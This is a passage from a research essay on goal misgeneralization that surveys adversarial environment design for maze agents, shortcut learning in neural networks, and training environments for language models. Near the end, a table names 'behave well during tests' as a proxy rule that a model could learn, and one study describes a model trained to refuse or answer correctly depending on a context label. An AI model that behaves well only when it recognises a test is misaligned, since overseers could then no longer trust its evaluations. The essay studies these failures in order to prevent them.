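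Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three-way game reaches an equilibrium. At this equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its behaviour alone, and the adversary and antagonist could not gain by changing theirs together. The pair then acts as a single player in a two-player zero-sum game, so the standard minimax theorem applies. Training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

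A further theorem shows that if some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then every minimax-regret policy does too, provided that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. In the cheese maze, where failure earns 0 and an immediate success earns 1, every reachable cheese must be worth more than half a point. With a discount factor of 0.999, this condition holds for any run of up to 128 steps. With 0.99, it does not hold if some cheese is 70 steps away, because a policy can then lose more reward by dawdling on the way to a nearby cheese than by missing the distant one.

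PAIRED improved navigation. On two difficult hand-designed mazes, its agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of 50 trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary. Agents trained with domain randomization never succeeded. But the adversary is hard to train. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that in a car-racing game it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

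Their alternative, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a list of the highest-regret levels found so far instead of using a network to build levels. Each round, it randomly chooses between two steps. In one, it draws new levels from a random generator, runs the policy on them without training it, estimates the regret, and adds the highest-regret levels to the list. In the other, it trains the policy on levels from the list and updates their regret estimates. As the policy masters a level, the level's estimated regret falls, and it eventually drops off the list.

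Jiang and colleagues show that training on new random levels, as the original version of level replay did, weakens the guarantee. If a fraction $q$ of training takes place on random levels and returns run from 0 to 1, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to $2q$, so the guarantee is empty at $q=1/2$. In the experiments, agents trained only on the listed levels also did better on mazes and racing tracks they had never seen.

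Replay can only keep levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm, ACCEL, that adds a third operation, editing levels. After training on a listed level, ACCEL makes a copy with a few random changes, such as an added or removed wall, and runs the policy on the copy without training on it. If the copy's estimated regret is high enough, ACCEL adds it to the list. Starting from empty rooms, the algorithm produced complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of hand-designed test mazes, while agents trained with robust level replay solved under 80%.

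ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so the neighbours of a good level are worth trying. Moving a wall in a separating maze, for example, usually leaves it separating. The assumption fails when the cheese moves, since one step out of the corner can raise a corner-seeker's regret from 0 to almost 1. ACCEL is therefore good at producing more separating levels once its list contains one. To find the first, it needs either a lucky draw from the random generator or an edit that can move the cheese.

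### Two ways to estimate the best return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust level replay and ACCEL, but not PAIRED, and combined each with two estimates of regret. The first needs no knowledge of the game:

$$\hat G(\pi,\theta)=\hat J_{\max}(\theta)-\hat J_{\text{latest}}(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\hat J_{\max}$ is the highest return that any run on the level has achieved so far, and $\hat J_{\text{latest}}$ is the current policy's average return. This regret estimate is close to one that Jiang and colleagues used. It fails when the policy has never done well on a level. For example, if no run has ever reached a displaced cheese, the estimated regret is zero, just as it would be if walls made the cheese unreachable.

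The second estimate replaces $\hat J_{\max}$ with the exact best return. In the cheese mazes, a shortest-path algorithm finds the distance $d$ from the mouse to the cheese, and the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. In the world with keys and chests, a program tries all 21,600 orders in which a mouse could use three keys to open three chests. This estimate is meant to simulate a better method than researchers currently have. A designer who can compute the best return on every level practically already has a program that performs the task.

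### A guarantee that does not mention the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that, under ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy in deployment (Theorem 1). They also showed that this cannot happen under minimax expected regret (Theorem 2). If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the share of separating levels in training or deployment.

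The proof takes one line:

$$G_R(\pi,\text{deploy})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G_R(\pi,\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G_R(\pi',\Lambda)+\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the deployment mixture is one of those the adversary could have chosen. The second follows from the definition of training to within $\varepsilon$ of its objective. In the third, the minimum is zero because a policy that observes the whole level can be optimal on every level at once. If the adversary is imperfect but its choices always come within $\eta$ of the highest regret, and training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result against those choices, the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\eta$.

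In the example for Theorem 1, with a tolerance of 0.02 and 1% separating levels, a policy lost more than 0.9 in deployment. Theorem 2 limits the loss to 0.02, but the same tolerance is much harder to achieve here. A policy within 0.02 of the best average return may fail completely on one maze in fifty, whereas a policy with a worst-case regret of 0.02 loses at most 0.02 on every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible mixture must have a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. So the guarantee now depends mostly on whether training can get the worst-case regret down, rather than on how common separating levels are.

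It also assumes that the adversary can generate the separating levels and that the reward in them is correct.

### How the adversaries did against domain randomization

In the corner maze, domain randomization needed about 10% separating levels to generalize correctly. Every regret-based method did so with 1%, and some did so with less. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three grid worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

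That last result involves very few separating levels. ACCEL drew about one round of new levels for each round of training, so only about 16 of its roughly 1.6 million random mazes would have come from the separating generator. A mouse that trained on each of these once would hardly have learned from them. ACCEL instead added them to its list, made copies with different walls and starting squares, and trained on the copies for as long as the mouse did badly on them.

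All methods trained on the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones had the advantage of also playing many levels just to score them, and they took about twice as long to run. This extra experience probably doesn't explain the results, because in the world with the dish, domain randomization with 1.5 billion training steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did with 200 million. Those methods also kept performing well however conspicuous the researchers made the dish.

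When the random generator produced no separating levels, the outcome depended on which edits ACCEL could make. In the main experiments, edits could move walls and the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so ACCEL had no separating levels to copy and learned the proxy, as the other methods did. The researchers then let the last of its 12 edits put the cheese on a random square. This version filled its list with separating levels and could prevent goal misgeneralization. The researchers had to let the algorithm move the cheese, but they did not have to identify the corner as a proxy.

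A third version shows how much the copying matters. Its last edit moved the cheese to a random square with probability $\alpha$, the share of separating levels in the generator, and otherwise put it back in the corner. At $\alpha=0.01$, about 99 in 100 copies of a separating level would therefore be ordinary levels. This version did worse than the main version, even though it could create separating levels from scratch and the main version could not.

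### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in the world with keys and chests. The levels there that separate the intended concept from its proxy have only 3 chests, so a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the best return seen so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible return.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a mouse opens 2 of the 3 chests on every run of a separating level because it spends the rest of its time on keys. The best return seen and the average return are both 2, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. On an ordinary level, the same mouse opens 3 chests on half of its runs and 2 on the others, so the estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore prefers the ordinary level, even though the mouse has less to correct there.

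Replay makes the same mistake, but ACCEL makes it worse by filling its list with copies of the levels it has wrongly favoured. A newly edited level also has no history, so its best return comes from a single round of play. ACCEL handled this world well with exact regret, which suggests that the estimate was the problem. In the corner maze even the cruder estimate worked, presumably because a mouse that still explores a little will sometimes reach a displaced cheese by chance, and doing so once is enough to show how high a return the maze allows.

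Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does with its antagonist. This could help, but an antagonist that learns from the same levels may pick up the same proxy. If both agents run to the empty corner, the difference between their returns is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by placing the cheese elsewhere. PAIRED's guarantee excludes this case because it assumes that the adversary and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together, but real training may not reach that point.

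### When the highest regret teaches nothing

Even with an exact measure of regret, an adversary can choose the wrong levels if the agent cannot see the whole level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the left end of one and the right end of the other. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent can do no better than guess, so it averages 0, and its regret is 1 because a policy that knew the answer would always earn 1. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

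The regret in an ordinary maze can never exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The neglected levels may include those that separate the intended concept from its proxy. If the ordinary mazes had cheese in them, a mouse could run to an empty corner in every one and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

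Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this in a version of Theorem 2 for agents with a limited view. The possible loss in deployment grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the gap between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the regret that is unavoidable in deployment. If training includes the T-mazes and deployment has only fully solvable mazes, $g$ is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

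Beukman and colleagues' repair first finds a minimax-regret policy in the usual way. It then removes the levels that the adversary chose and freezes the policy's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in them. The adversary next maximizes regret over the remaining levels, and the policy improves wherever its behaviour is not frozen. Repeating this never raises the worst-case regret on the levels not yet chosen and does not change the regret on the levels already removed.

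The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this by building several lists of levels in sequence. Each new list rejects levels where the agent's whole run could also have happened on a level from an earlier list. In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels showed the agent which lever was correct, while others hid the answer and had stakes ten times as high. Random guessing gives a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while no policy can have a regret above 2 when it is visible. Robust level replay trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers and failed on those with visible ones. ReMiDi did as well as robust level replay when the answer was hidden and always chose the correct lever when it was visible.

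These experiments were built to provoke stagnation, which Beukman and colleagues note has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. This is partly because crude estimates of regret hide it. The best return seen in real runs can be lower than what a policy with inside knowledge would earn, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given run could have happened on an earlier level, which is easy in a small maze but may be impractical elsewhere.

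### Newer scores and the levels they discard

Partly because of these problems, some recent work has moved away from regret. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe the main alternative, called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's score is

$$p(1-p)$$

which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels, since exact regret is out of reach in complicated worlds. *GenEnv* (2025) applies a related idea to language-model agents. One model invents tasks for another, and its reward depends on how close the second model's success rate comes to a target.

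Both scores filter out impossible levels and ones the agent has mastered, but they could easily filter out separating levels too. If a mouse reaches a displaced cheese once in 100 runs, that maze scores 0.0099, the same as a maze it solves 99 times out of 100. If it never reaches the cheese, the maze scores zero, even though the regret is as high as it can be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. It might work while the mouse still goes sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, but once it consistently heads for the corner, it would rarely see the mazes that could correct it.

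In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) keep regret but try to estimate it better. They object that estimating regret from the best return seen so far overlooks the hardest levels, where no run has gone well yet. Another common estimate averages the cases where the agent did better than its value function predicted, but on hard levels it usually does worse. They instead look for points in a run where the value function predicted a good outcome that the agent failed to get. They also have the adversary build each level while the agent explores it, which gives the adversary feedback on individual choices instead of a single score for the finished level.

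This should suit the search for proxies, because a value function that has learned to associate the corner with reward will overestimate the reward when the corner is empty. However, value functions also overestimate unsolvable levels. Mead and colleagues deal with this by scoring any level the agent has never solved as zero. That rule would also discard a separating maze if the mouse had never found the cheese in it. Distinguishing such a maze from one where the cheese is walled in requires information from outside the agent's own runs, such as a shortest-path calculation or a second agent with a different history.

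### Adversaries that write new worlds

The grid-world adversaries could change only what their programmers had made adjustable. A language model that writes environments as code has far more freedom. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. In each round, the model writes several variations of the current environment, and the system keeps the one where the existing policies do worst. The model then writes new policies for that environment, and the system keeps the best. Finally, the system chooses how often to use each policy it has collected to maximize the lowest average success rate on any environment so far. This keeps the agent from forgetting how to handle earlier environments.

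COvolve's adversary minimizes return, so it too has an incentive to produce impossible levels. Sygkounas and colleagues rely on handwritten checks that a maze can be solved, and mention regret as a possible improvement. With such checks, a return-minimizing adversary could still find levels that separate the cheese from the corner, because an agent that seeks the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. But these levels would be hard to distinguish by return from long mazes, where even the best policy earns little.

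*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, links PAIRED to later systems that generate environments for language-model agents. OMNI-EPIC writes the code for an environment and the code that decides when a task is over, and keeps tasks that are both learnable and new. ZeroGUI generates tasks from what is on a computer screen and uses a vision-language model to judge success from screenshots. Generated environments make the first assumption of Theorem 2 easier to satisfy, because a model may change things that no programmer made adjustable. The second assumption becomes harder to check when a model also supplies the reward.

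Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope the method will improve as AI does, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing rare levels with high regret. That seems likely, but to measure the regret, the adversary also has to know how well an agent with the right goal would have done. A stronger model can supply that figure only if it pursues the intended goal in the levels where the weaker one does not.

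## Why a learner may keep a proxy after separation

A learner can keep relying on a proxy even when its training data contain many separating cases. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI and found that it judged "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences use the same words. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, point out that 10% of the training pairs with that kind of overlap were not entailments, so the training data contradicted the rule that such overlap means entailment. BERT also had the information to do better, since simple classifiers can recover who did what to whom from its internal representations with more than 90% accuracy.

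A learner may keep using a proxy for at least four reasons. The proxy may be easier to extract than the intended concept, or the learner may have acquired it first. The learner may also switch to a second proxy when the first one fails, or it may stop using a proxy only in situations that look like the separating cases.

### Reliable features and easy ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). To vary the two separately, they built artificial data in which each example had one number for the intended feature and one for the proxy, both tending to be positive for one class and negative for the other. They set each feature's availability by multiplying its number by an amplification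 factor before mixing both numbers into a 100-dimensional input.

The intended feature indicated the correct class in 90% of examples, and the proxy was never more reliable than that. Even when the two were equally reliable, they indicated different classes in about 12% of examples. The networks still relied more on the more amplified feature, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

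Linear networks had hardly any bias toward the stronger feature. The toy value function was also linear and gave most of the credit to the stronger feature, but its two features always occurred together. When the features sometimes disagree, a linear model has a single best pair of weights, and amplifying a feature only shrinks its best weight in proportion. Gradient descent may still take a long time to reach those weights.

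For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common kind of non-linear unit, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule. If feature $i$ has amplification $a_i$ and averages $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, the network is more sensitive to the first feature when

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2$$

Predictivity rises with $\mu$, so under this rule, higher availability can make up for lower predictivity. A proxy with half the $\mu$ of the intended feature wins if its amplification is more than twice as large.

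The amount of space a feature takes up in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. The classifier relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted, though none of these changes affected how often the two matched. Designers can therefore weaken a proxy by making it less conspicuous as well as by adding separating cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made their proxy more conspicuous by entering the dish's position six times in their agents' input, and domain randomization then needed more separating levels.

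### How many counterexamples an easy proxy takes

Lovering and colleagues measured how the number of separating cases needed depends on how hard the intended feature is relative to the proxy. They trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the proxy. The intended feature was sometimes just as easy, such as the presence of the number 1, and sometimes much harder, such as the first and last numbers being equal. They measured difficulty by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a classifier that learns along the way. The labels for the presence of a 1 took about 300 bits, and those for equal first and last numbers took about 398,000.

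With the easy feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training sequences separated the feature from the proxy, but with the hardest feature it kept using the proxy even when a large share of the sequences contradicted it.

Every separating case in this experiment had the proxy without the intended feature. Some networks seem to have learned to require both features, since they recognised sequences with both but did badly on sequences with only the intended one.

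Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 20 pairings of a grammatical rule with a proxy. In one pairing, the rule governed where words such as "ever" may appear, and the proxy was the presence of a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" follows the rule and contains a negation, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation but breaks the rule. For each pairing, they recorded the smallest share of separating cases at which a model scored almost perfectly. The easier the rule was to extract relative to its proxy, the smaller this share tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract than the proxy, models learned it without any separating cases. The researchers note that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes the preference.

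Pretraining also affects which features a model prefers. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on different amounts of text, then trained them on tasks that either of two features could solve. One feature was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The researchers replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with separating cases and looked for the share at which the models began to favor the grammatical feature.

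| Words of pretraining text | Share of separating cases at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none needed |

When only one feature fit the labels, most of the models could learn it, including most of those with little pretraining. So they could represent the grammatical features long before they preferred them. The preference also depended on the proxy. The models mostly ignored sentence length but strongly favored capital letters. In one task with capitals as the proxy, the model with the most pretraining needed 10 separating cases among 10,000 examples, while the one pretrained on a billion words needed about 100.

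These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is more informative than the percentages. If that trend has continued, a current model should need very few separating cases for features this simple. Warstadt and colleagues expect features that depend on meaning and knowledge of the world to take more pretraining.

A newer test suggests that plentiful data can sometimes overcome an easy proxy. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, with simpler feedforward networks. Each feature depended on whether an odd number of bits in a hidden subset were 1, the kind of rule that survived the half fraction of the cheese experiment. Features with more bits are harder to learn. In one experiment, the data contained an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time and a second feature whose size and reliability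 varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case.

Paren also tested five easy features that were each right 60% of the time, alongside a harder one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training data but generally failed to learn the reliable feature when it had 10 or more bits. When the easy features had only 2 bits each, this happened at 14 bits. Unlimited fresh examples helped the feedforward network but often made the transformer worse.

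The transformer did poorly partly because it wasn't trained for long enough. After 10,000 updates on a single 18-bit feature, its accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 examples but 50.1%, no better than guessing, with 80,000 examples. With ten times as many updates, accuracy with the larger set rose to 100%. If this carries over to realistic data, adding varied examples without training for longer could leave a network worse at the intended task.

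Rare separating cases slow down even simple learners, as the linear example of cheese and corner predicts. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a problem that a linear classifier can solve perfectly. During training, the classifier's accuracy stayed for a long time at the level that the proxy alone allows, and for longer when fewer examples contradicted the proxy.

### Values left over from earlier training

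A proxy can also persist because the agent learned it in an earlier stage of training. Brown and Young studied this with agents that sought coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 agents on one object and then another, with 3 million steps per stage. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

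A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out test pairs, excluding near ties. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including 190 additional agents that the researchers trained with distractors, which are objects that give no reward.

Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept their preferences from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained less than usual. For example, after training on a red cross, an agent that had already trained on another red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages made a noticeable difference when the goals shared a feature, but little difference when they had nothing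 in common.

Brown and Young's latent policy gradient model reproduces these effects with ten adjustable numbers per agent instead of the real network's 4.8 million parameters. Let $\phi$ list an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has, and let $w$ be the agent's ten numbers. A matrix $S$, the same for all agents, describes how readily they learn each feature and how much they confuse one with another. The object's value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, and the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)$ when it is the only object in the maze, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

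Training increases this probability, but a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\tau$, stops the value from rising beyond $1/\tau$. If a stage starts from $w_0$ and continues until the goal reaches this value, it ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the amount of value the goal still lacks, and the rest of the formula divides that amount among the goal's features. Suppose the target value is 1, every feature starts at zero, and agents learn all features equally easily without confusing them.

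| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both objects mixed in one stage | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when its stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be shared, so the cross shape gets half of what it would have got alone. The diamond keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage. Psychologists call the first effect blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

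The model also includes something like availability, through $S$. With the fitted values and a start from zero, an agent trained on a black cross would put 87% of the value on the shape, while one trained on a red diamond would put 56% on the colour. So shape mattered more on average, but colour could still matter more for particular objects, as it did when an earlier maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line.

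The runs with distractors are closer to real separation, because an old proxy can now appear without reward. Let $\Pi_g$, $\Pi_d$ and $\Pi_0$ be the modelled probabilities of reaching the goal first, the distractor first, or neither. If the agent does not confuse features, each update changes the values in proportion to

$$(1-\Pi_g)\,\phi^{(g)}-\Pi_d\,\phi^{(d)}$$

where $\phi^{(g)}$ and $\phi^{(d)}$ are the features of the goal and the distractor. With a red cross as the goal and a red diamond as the distractor, the cross shape gains value and the diamond shape loses it. Redness changes in proportion to $1-\Pi_g-\Pi_d$, which is $\Pi_0$, so an agent that always reaches one of the two objects learns nothing more about colour.

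The loss from choosing diamonds shrinks as the agent chooses them less often. Training can therefore stop while the agent still values diamonds somewhat, as long as it values crosses more. The agent would then pass every test that offers both objects, but might still go to a diamond when there is no cross. To remove this remaining value, a designer would probably need mazes where the agent has to choose between a diamond and something it hardly values.

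Brown and Young's results support this account only indirectly. They fitted the model to runs without distractors and used it to predict runs with distractors. Its error was 0.154, close to the 0.151 when fitted to all the data and far below the 0.366 of random guessing. But their analysis of persistence and blocking covers only runs without distractors, so it does not measure how much a distractor weakens an old preference.

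The order of training may also matter less than the individual examples suggest. On the full data, a version of the model that ignored order had an error of 0.153, only slightly worse than the 0.151 of the model that included it, while a version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204. All the agents used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, with a single run for each training history. Even so, it seems safer to include separating cases from the start than to add them after the agent has learned to value the proxy.

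### Removing one proxy can strengthen another

Designers usually separate only the proxies they know about. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) summarises the consequence that Li and colleagues described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023): measures against one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

The toy value function shows one way this can happen. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner and under a lamp, and all three features are equally strong. Each gets a third of the 10 points, about 3.3. The designers then vary the corner independently of the other two, and its weight falls to zero. The cheese and the lamp still occur together, so the update raises both to 5. The mouse no longer values corners, but it values lamps 50% more than before. If the lamp is more available than the cheese, it gets most of the points that the corner loses.

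The edited sentence pairs that Joshi and He studied had a similar side effect, since they strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Proxies can also weaken one another. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, suggests that a model may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present. This would make sense if the two shortcuts share credit during training. The paper describes the effects of such interactions as unknown.

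A second proxy is easy to overlook. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how early a network learns each feature of the Waterbirds pictures. The measurement clearly showed the background as a shortcut. The network had also come to use the fact that most of the birds were land birds, but the measurement did not reveal this shortcut because the network at first learned it more slowly than the intended feature.

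Tests that cover only the proxy the designers removed will miss a switch to another proxy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the usual evaluations for checking whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts but not whether it uses meaningful features instead. In the lamp example, a mouse could pass every test with an empty corner and still run to a lamp with no cheese under it.

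### Different behaviour in recognisable contexts

A learner may also drop a proxy only where training penalised it. If the mazes that separate the cheese from the corner had a different wall colour from the others, a mouse could earn every training reward by learning to seek the cheese in those mazes and the corner in the rest.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models to generalize in this way. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of the same multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on the answers of two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 such answers, the model gave its name as Alice about half the time and Bob the other half.

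Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell sharply.

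To explain this, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has probability $w_i$, set by an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks. Gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Alice earns more than average under label A, so her probability rises at Bob's expense. Nothing in the formula depends on how either of them behaves under label B.

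They also prove that if several policies share the highest training reward, the one that was most probable at the start becomes increasingly probable relative to the others. When every training maze has its cheese in the corner, a policy that seeks cheese and one that seeks corners earn the same reward, so a small initial preference for corners could grow even though the reward doesn't favour it.

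The effect also appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with 20 policies that each answered under three of six labels. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after a certain point. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 fixed the refusals for those years, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

The researchers call their construction simple and artificial. The model learned both characters in the first stage of training, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select such a policy when it already exists, but not that ordinary training would create one. Language models that behave well only in familiar formats may be a natural case. Designers can at least avoid giving separating cases an obvious mark, such as the traces that human editors left in film reviews.

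Mixing the labels may not be enough. If each label appears on half the training questions, Alice and Bob earn the same average reward, and the formula predicts no change. A real network could presumably learn to answer under both labels, but it would have to develop a policy that neither character has.

### When the network already has the right feature

Networks that rely on a proxy often learn the intended feature as well, which makes the problem look easier to fix. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that it can be enough to retrain only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. They left the earlier layers unchanged and fitted new final weights on a small balanced set, in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. This works only if the earlier layers already extract the intended feature.

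The method also avoids much of the delay in the linear example, because with a balanced set and fixed features, distinguishing the concept from the proxy is a small and much better-conditioned problem. BERT's mistake about the lawyer and the judge is consistent with this explanation, since its representations encoded who followed whom. Warstadt and colleagues' finding that models represent grammatical features long before they tend to rely on them is also consistent with it.

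However, *Peel, Don't Whack* objects that last-layer retraining, like several related methods, needs labels for the proxy as well as the task. To balance birds against backgrounds, for instance, someone must record the background of each picture. The retrained layer can still use any proxy that nobody labelled, and may use it more than before.

The model may also represent the intended feature too weakly or not at all. Lovering and colleagues warn that an easy feature can hide a harder one, so a model trained on a task may never become sensitive to the feature it needs. In Paren's data with five easy features, the networks often failed to learn the hard one, so training a new last layer would probably not have recovered it.

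Retraining the last layer leaves the proxy in the layers below, and even training the whole network on balanced data may not remove it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that one type of proxy in artificial data stayed easy to extract from a network's representations even when it was unrelated to the label in training, while another type faded. A proxy that remains could presumably regain its influence if later training data made it predictive.

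A similar repair might suit a brain-like AGI. Its world-model would learn about cheese and corners by predicting what happens, whether or not either brought reward, so only the value function would need correcting. The designers would still have to supply situations where the cheese is not in the corner, and a hand-coded reward that scores those situations correctly.

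## Varied training environments for language models

Unlike maze agents, language models begin alignment training with concepts such as honesty, harm and sabotage, which they learned in pretraining. Alignment training therefore mostly has to determine which of these concepts govern behaviour. But a conversation has many more features than a maze, and some that are unrelated to good conduct can still accompany it throughout training.

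### What an environment contains

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment for a language-model agent by the actions it allows, the observations it returns and the rewards it gives. The agent can write a reply or call a tool, such as a web browser or an email program. It then sees, for example, a web page or the output of some code, and may earn a reward for a correct answer.

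Designers usually control four parts of a training environment. The system prompt is an opening text that gives the model its role and goals. The tool definitions list the programs it can call. The user message contains the request. For scoring, either a program checks the result or a second language model compares it with written criteria.

Suppose every training environment is a chat in which a user asks for something plainly harmful, and the model is rewarded for refusing. The intended concept is acting well, but the model would get just as much reward by following a narrower rule.

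| What the training situations share | Rule that also fits them | A case that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| A chat with no tools | Behave well in chats | An agent with access to company email has a chance to do harm |
| A plainly harmful request | Refuse requests that sound alarming | A harmless request that a harmful shortcut would complete faster |
| A scene that looks like a test | Behave well during tests | A scene with no sign of a test, where misconduct still loses reward |

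Writing enough varied environments by hand would take too long, so developers increasingly generate them automatically. Symbolic synthesis builds an environment from code and explicit rules, which makes the feedback reliable. Neural synthesis uses a network to predict what the agent would see after each action, which offers almost unlimited variety but is less reliable. According to the survey, researchers have good ways to check that an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring diversity, complexity and realism. This gap makes it harder to separate a concept from its proxies, because ten thousand correctly scored chats may all lack tools. A general measure of diversity might also miss a shared feature like this, since a million mazes can have different layouts and still all have their cheese in the corner.

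### Practising on the test

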